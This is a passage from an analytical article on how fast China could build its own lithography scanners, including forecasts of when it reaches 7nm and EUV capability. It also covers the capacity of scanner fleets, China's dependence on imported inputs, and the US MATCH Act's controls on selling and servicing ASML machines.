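Some of the knowledge is in people's heads, and China has hired some of them, including the former ASML employees on the EUV prototype. A few hires can make a large difference. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, earlier brought engineers with him to SMIC and helped turn it into a global player. Espionage is another route. China has hacked ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML said the loss was probably not material to its business.

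Financial incentives are also different in China. ASML's suppliers had little way of knowing whether EUV research would ever be profitable, while Chinese suppliers have state funding and a clear national goal. They may also have a larger market. Early demand for ASML's EUV machines was in the tens per year, and AI Futures Project thinks China could want more than a hundred.

Finally, Chinese engineers have AI systems that ASML's engineers lacked in the 2010s. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster, but people would still have to polish the lenses and run the wafers. The forecasters count the effect of AI among their largest uncertainties.

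SMEE could progress more slowly than ASML did because China's component suppliers are weaker than ASML's were and its chipmakers are less useful partners. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep its EUV work going, and a TSMC director described ASML and TSMC as "one team". SMIC is far smaller and less experienced than those chipmakers, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a fault in a wafer. If yields are already poor, they also have fewer good wafers to test with. Controls on other chipmaking tools make such testing harder.

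Chinese chipmakers' preference for ASML's machines has held back domestic ones too, though the controls and state pressure are now weakening it.

Knowing which approach worked helps most where ASML spent years on dead ends, as it did in EUV. In immersion, most of the remaining work is refining a design whose basic principles are well known. That takes long periods of running wafers, finding faults and fixing them, which a stolen blueprint can only partly shorten. Chinese toolmakers could plausibly develop immersion somewhat faster than ASML did, but doubling ASML's pace would require much closer cooperation with Chinese chipmakers than anyone has yet reported.

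### What the Aishengna news changes

ASML's shares fell by more than 8% on the day news broke that a Chinese company was producing immersion scanners (Potkin, Reuters, 2026), but the news has a much smaller effect on the forecast.

AI Futures Project had already allowed for Chinese immersion scanners going into production soon. It expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine in 2027 like the NXT:1950i, which ASML released in 2009. ASML took six years to get from that machine to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's 7nm production followed three years later. At the same pace, China would have its own equivalent of the NXT:1980Di in 2033 and use it for 7nm production in 2036, the same dates as before.

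If Aishengna's scanner already matches the NXT:1950i in 2026, both dates move a year earlier. If it is only as good as ASML's systems of 2007, both dates move a year later, because the forecasters assumed China had reached that level in 2025. The scanner reportedly needs more testing, which makes the second case at least as likely as the first.

If the reports are right, China has moved from testing a prototype to building a small series, and the state was willing to pay for it before the machine was ready. That makes the project less likely to stall at the prototype stage. But the forecast would move by several years only if SMIC used many of these scanners in its ordinary production, which AI Futures Project considers a far better signal than any announcement from SMEE.

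### What the other estimates measure

Other forecasters give dates that seem to contradict these. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of milestone.

In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. This is a calendar lag, the time between the leaders reaching a milestone and China reaching it, but people easily mistake it for a wait that starts in 2024. Adding the lag to 2018, when TSMC began 7nm production, puts Chinese 7nm production between 2028 and 2033. Counting from 2024 instead puts it between 2034 and 2039. He did not tie the figure to a particular machine, so it is compatible with almost any view.

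Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more specific in an interview in March 2026. Asked whether China would have fully indigenous DUV by 2030, he answered "I think for sure." He ruled out machines with Japanese lenses or stages, but did not say whether the machines would be able to make 7nm chips, or even whether they would use immersion. He guessed that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by then, but called the number "a shot in the dark".

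Patel also expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make many of them. He said ASML needed five to seven years to get from a machine that worked in the laboratory to mass production in a factory. If China first has working machines in 2030 and takes as long as ASML did, it would begin mass production between 2035 and 2037. That is close to the early end of AI Futures Project's range, although Patel sounds much more optimistic.

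UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031 counting from September 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The reported UBS milestone does not specify 7nm capability, so it may not be comparable with AI Futures Project's dates, which are several years later. ASML took five years to get from its first immersion scanner in 2004 to the NXT:1950i, and the same pace would put a good Chinese 28nm-class machine at the later end of the UBS range. UBS thinks a viable Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

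Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, makes the same distinction in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). He thinks China could demonstrate an EUV system once but is unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years.

In a 2021 survey, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked seven industry experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. This is a different question again, because China could make all the 7nm chips it wanted on expensive, slow machines without having such an industry. The survey is more useful on what holds Chinese toolmakers back. The experts rated skilled people as the most important bottleneck, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and the chance to examine existing chipmaking machines combined.

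The Chinese academics and executives who called for a Chinese ASML suggested aiming for stable production at 14nm and a trial run of an entirely domestic 7nm line. AI Futures Project discusses this target as a possible guide to the five-year plan that runs to 2030. A trial line around 2030 would be consistent with large-scale 7nm production a few years later.

The estimates mostly agree when grouped by milestone. Chinese immersion scanners could be in routine use for 28nm-class chips by about 2030. Large-scale 7nm production with these scanners is more likely in the mid-2030s, and large-scale EUV production around 2040. The 7nm date is the least well supported of the three because almost no one except AI Futures Project has estimated it.

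### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few people have made forecasts about Chinese lithography that anyone could later check. The think tank RAND ran a website, now closed, that combined the predictions of many forecasters. One of its questions, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022), was whether SMEE would add a machine to the products on its website that year. Sixty people made 284 forecasts. Their final probability was 3%, and SMEE listed nothing new.

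This was a correct forecast but an easy one. The question closed on 1 November, when SMEE had only two months left.

The crowd did worse on a harder question. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), it gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion scanner that could process at least 140 wafers per hour before 2026. Prototypes did not count. Forecasting ended in November 2024, 13 months before the deadline. The answer was almost certainly no, because the best machine reported in 2025 was Yuliangsheng's, and SMIC was still testing it.

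The 37% forecast was high for a country with no immersion scanner known to be on trial in a factory, though it was not wrong just because the event did not happen. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the same crowd gave a 45% chance that a Chinese EUV machine would run at 90 wafers per hour or more before 2030. That is hard to reconcile with UBS's view, or even with Patel's. RAND did not score either question, so participants had less reason to be careful.

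RAND planned from the start to compare the crowd's answers with those of its own analysts, as the researcher Ying Yi Dang explained in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares the crowd with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, consider one another's reasoning and then revise. Both groups forecast what China could do by 2026 and by 2030.

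According to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the experts and the crowd named similar influences on China's progress, but the experts put more stress on how little time China had and were slightly more accurate. Only the 2026 deadline had passed by then, so if accuracy means closeness to the outcome, the experts probably just gave a somewhat lower probability than the crowd's 37%. One such result is weak evidence about which method is better, and the 2030 question still has three years left.

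## Getting from a catch-up date to the life of the controls

Even if the forecasts are right and Chinese immersion scanners reach large-scale 7nm production in 2035, the controls could hold for more or less than the nine years until then. China could make AI chips in quantity well before that date on machines it did not build, and it could still depend on foreign suppliers well after it.

### Making 7nm chips on ASML's machines

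China reached 7nm without catching up in lithography, because SMIC used ASML's immersion scanners and multiple patterning. The process is also respectable. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis figure of about 0.14 for SMIC's defect density at 7nm (the usual unit is defects per square centimetre), roughly double that of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes.

The effect of that difference depends on the size of the chip. In the simplest model of yield, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−defect density × chip area). For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the shares are about 87% at SMIC and 93% at TSMC. For an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, they are about 43% and 66%. SMIC would therefore have to process about 50% more wafers than TSMC to get the same number of working AI chips, which would take more scanner time.

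AI Futures Project argues that until domestic machines are good enough, China can expand 7nm production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. That is a little too strong, because SMIC can also move scanners from older products, as SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2023, though it would then make fewer of those older chips.

China has many DUV machines to draw on. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, although that count does not separate immersion machines from dry ones. China can still buy the NXT:1980Di for factories outside the restrictions, and those factories could take over orders for older chips, freeing SMIC's scanners for 7nm.

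### How many wafers a fleet can print

A simple formula gives the output of a group of scanners:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours × uptime ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of the month a machine runs. The table uses a 30-day month of 720 hours and an illustrative 40 exposures per wafer. The fleets of five and 20 match Aishengna's reported production plans for 2026 and 2027. The speeds and uptimes are assumptions, apart from ASML's figure of 275 wafers per hour for the NXT:1980Di.

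| Fleet | Wafers per hour | Uptime | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 early Chinese machines | 50 | 50% | 2,250 |
| 20 early Chinese machines | 50 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 5 improved Chinese machines | 140 | 70% | about 8,800 |
| 20 improved Chinese machines | 140 | 70% | about 35,000 |
| 1 NXT:1980Di | 275 | 80% | about 4,000 |

Making the machines faster and more reliable raises output almost as much as building four times as many. The 20 scanners in a headline could therefore produce 9,000 wafers a month or 35,000, depending on their speed and reliability.

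On these assumptions, five early Chinese machines would do less work than a single NXT:1980Di. One Dutch export licence could add more capacity than everything Aishengna plans to build in 2026. Aishengna's machines are meant for three customers, including the memory maker CXMT, which needs immersion scanners for its own multiple patterning. Tom's Hardware gives a projection of about 350,000 wafers a month for CXMT by the end of 2026, so SMIC would have to share a small supply with a very large user.

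The 40-exposure figure is the weakest number here. One published comparison, cited by Tom's Hardware, puts a 7nm process without EUV at roughly 19 masks for multiple patterning, compared with about 10 for a TSMC process that uses EUV. The count stops at the second layer of metal wiring and leaves out layers that need just one exposure, so the total must be higher than 19. The 20 improved machines would print about 47,000 wafers a month at 30 exposures and about 23,500 at 60. The comparisons between fleets stay the same because the exposure count changes every row by the same factor.

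### Giving Chinese machines the easier layers

A Chinese scanner can increase China's output of 7nm chips even if it can't make them on its own. If it can print only the easier half of the 40 exposures, each exposure it takes over frees an ASML machine to print one of the hard ones.

On the assumptions in the table, ten NXT:1980Di machines would print about 40,000 wafers a month. If 20 improved Chinese machines took over most of the easier exposures, the combined fleet could print about 75,000. China would then have nearly doubled its 7nm output with scanners that don't meet AI Futures Project's milestone, which requires machines capable of 7nm production. This is the most serious problem with treating the catch-up date as the end of the controls.

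The real gain would be smaller because each lens distorts the pattern slightly differently, which makes layers printed on two makers' machines harder to line up than layers from one maker's. A factory can avoid that problem by moving whole products, such as 28nm chips, to the Chinese scanners and keeping the ASML machines for 7nm. Chinese chipmakers are reportedly trying the new machines on simpler chips, which would fit such a plan, but they may just be being cautious.

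### What a factory needs besides the scanner

China could also build a good immersion scanner and still need foreign suppliers to use it. A machine called a track coats the wafer with photoresist and bakes it before each exposure, then develops the pattern afterwards. Tom's Hardware describes how far Chinese suppliers trail in tracks, photoresist and the main parts of the scanner.

| Input | Leading suppliers | China's position |
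|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist | Four Japanese companies, with 72.5% of the market | Under 1% of immersion resist |
| Coating track | Tokyo Electron, with 89% of the market in 2022 | Kingsemi has reached 28nm-class tracks and is aiming for 14nm |
| ArF laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% | RSLaser has a prototype for 90nm- and 65nm-class machines |
| Projection optics | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | Reported use of Zeiss lenses in Yuliangsheng's machine |

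Lasers and optics are parts of the scanner, so a forecast for a fully Chinese scanner should already include the time to develop them. Adding more years for them would count the same delay twice. Photoresist and tracks are separate products, so China could reach the scanner milestone while still importing both.

Photoresist would give foreign governments the most leverage, because a factory cut off from it has to stop once its stock runs out, while a scanner already in China can run for years. Chinese suppliers have also been slow to turn samples into sales. Nata Opto-electronic's ArF resist passed a customer's tests in December 2020, but the company still had little volume when its project won official acceptance in 2024. The chairman of another supplier, Xuzhou B&C, says mass production of China's core advanced resists is five years away. But Japan would have to agree to use this leverage,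 at a cost to its own companies.

Controls can also outlast the catch-up date because the rest of the industry keeps advancing. TSMC now makes 2nm chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that chipmakers were replacing multiple patterning with cheaper single EUV exposures, partly in memory production. A Chinese company that matched the NXT:1980Di in 2035 would be matching a machine from 2015, and Chinese factories would still need several exposures for layers that their competitors print in one. China would then have its own immersion machines, but the controls on EUV would continue to limit the quality of its chips, perhaps until about 2040.

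### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in the US House of Representatives want to end China's remaining access to ASML's immersion machines. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or MATCH Act, would cover every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay, throughout China except at existing factories that foreign companies own and run.

As introduced in April, the bill gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they do not, the United States would claim authority over any of their companies' machines that contain any controlled American content, or chips made with American technology. The bill also names SMEE among the companies that Congress considers important to China's military-civil programme. It would block supplies to the factories of Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers.

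The servicing rules may matter more than the sales ban. The bill defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. In the capacity formula, a fall in uptime from 80% to 40% has the same effect as scrapping half the machines. That would cut the output of the ten NXT:1980Di machines by about 20,000 wafers a month, nearly nine times the output of the five early Chinese scanners.

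FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few" years. These measures would push the fleet toward obsolescence, but how quickly depends on how well Chinese engineers can maintain the machines and find parts. Servicing is already partly restricted. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most of its tools in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls.

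Lawmakers have since changed the terms. The middle column below comes from the U.S. Congress's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered to the annual defence bill in June. The last column follows Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

| | April bill | June amendment | Reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
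| Licences for sales | Denial | Presumption of denial | Restricted, exact terms not yet public |
| Servicing of restricted tools | Denial | Licence required | US permission required |
| Expiry | 5 years after enactment | 5 years after enactment | Not yet public |

A permission requirement could work almost like a ban or almost like the present system, depending on how officials use it. The effect on China's existing machines is therefore hard to predict even if the bill passes.

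On 4 December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to BillTrack50. That spring's revisions left its limits on immersion machines intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. By July lawmakers were trying to add the act to the defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval needed to attach all three. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but leaders had not yet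 released the final text of this one.

European governments object to a U.S. chip export control bill that would extend American control over European exports. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said afterwards, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have reason to stress the split, but the officials spoke on the record. If that opposition weakened Dutch enforcement, the controls could become less effective even if Chinese toolmakers made no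 progress.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that no future administration could undo the controls on its own, but that would be true only while the law was in force. If the bill keeps its five-year limit and becomes law this month, it will expire in December 2031, just before the earliest date in AI Futures Project's range for Chinese 7nm-capable scanners. Congress could renew it, or a president could keep similar controls under other powers, but one of them would have to decide to do so before the forecast dates for China to catch up.

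The April text includes a catch-up test that covers equipment China and the other listed countries do not make in high volume at a standard comparable to the market leader's. But the text also lists immersion scanners by name, so a Chinese machine made in that volume and to that standard would not automatically end the controls on them.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says that the controls have drawn China's chip industry and the state together. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that ASML makes a similar argument against the MATCH Act, saying a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. ASML has an interest in saying so, since the bill threatens its sales and servicing work in China. Service and upgrades worldwide brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second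 quarter.

The best evidence for Triolo's view is that Chinese chipmakers mostly ignored domestic scanners before the controls and are now testing them. AI Futures Project also reports "bumper sales" of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools as chipmakers switched to them in response to the controls.

Beijing wanted its own lithography machines long before anyone restricted them. SMEE's first state project dates from 2002, and the official targets for immersion and EUV machines date from 2015. The Dutch government did not block the EUV sale to SMIC until 2019.

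Those dates show that the state was already committed, but not that its chipmakers were, and Triolo's argument depends only on the controls having won the chipmakers over. However, the controls have also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and advice. Demand is not enough by itself, since lithography has stayed behind etching and deposition despite similar pressure to buy Chinese. The controls' net effect on the catch-up date is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese lithography would have developed without them.

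Even if the controls speed up substitution, they could still be worthwhile for the governments that impose them. Suppose they bring a Chinese 7nm-capable scanner forward from 2040 to 2035. China would gain five years of domestic supply but would have spent more than a decade without ASML's best machines. With no controls, it could have bought those machines, and the date of a Chinese equivalent would hardly have mattered for its AI chips.

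The substitution argument is stronger against controls on equipment for ordinary chips. Blocking sales of this equipment gives Chinese toolmakers many new customers. It affects AI chips only indirectly, by making it harder for SMIC to free its better scanners to make them. The MATCH Act would cover such sales, because it applies to every immersion scanner and to most factories in China.

### A chip gap is not a model gap

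Controls on lithography limit the number and quality of chips China can make. The controls affect AI models only indirectly, because Chinese developers can also get computing power from chips made elsewhere. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China last quarter, Faisal reports, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers bring in computers with Nvidia chips. Chinese companies also use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

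The AI Overwatch Act, which is attached to the defence bill along with the MATCH Act, targets that remote access and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it works, Chinese developers will depend more on domestic chips, so the lithography controls will affect them more.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is a poor measure of how well lithography controls work, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. The gap also reflects only the best model each side can produce, while a chip shortage may first reduce how many experiments researchers can run and how many people can use a model.
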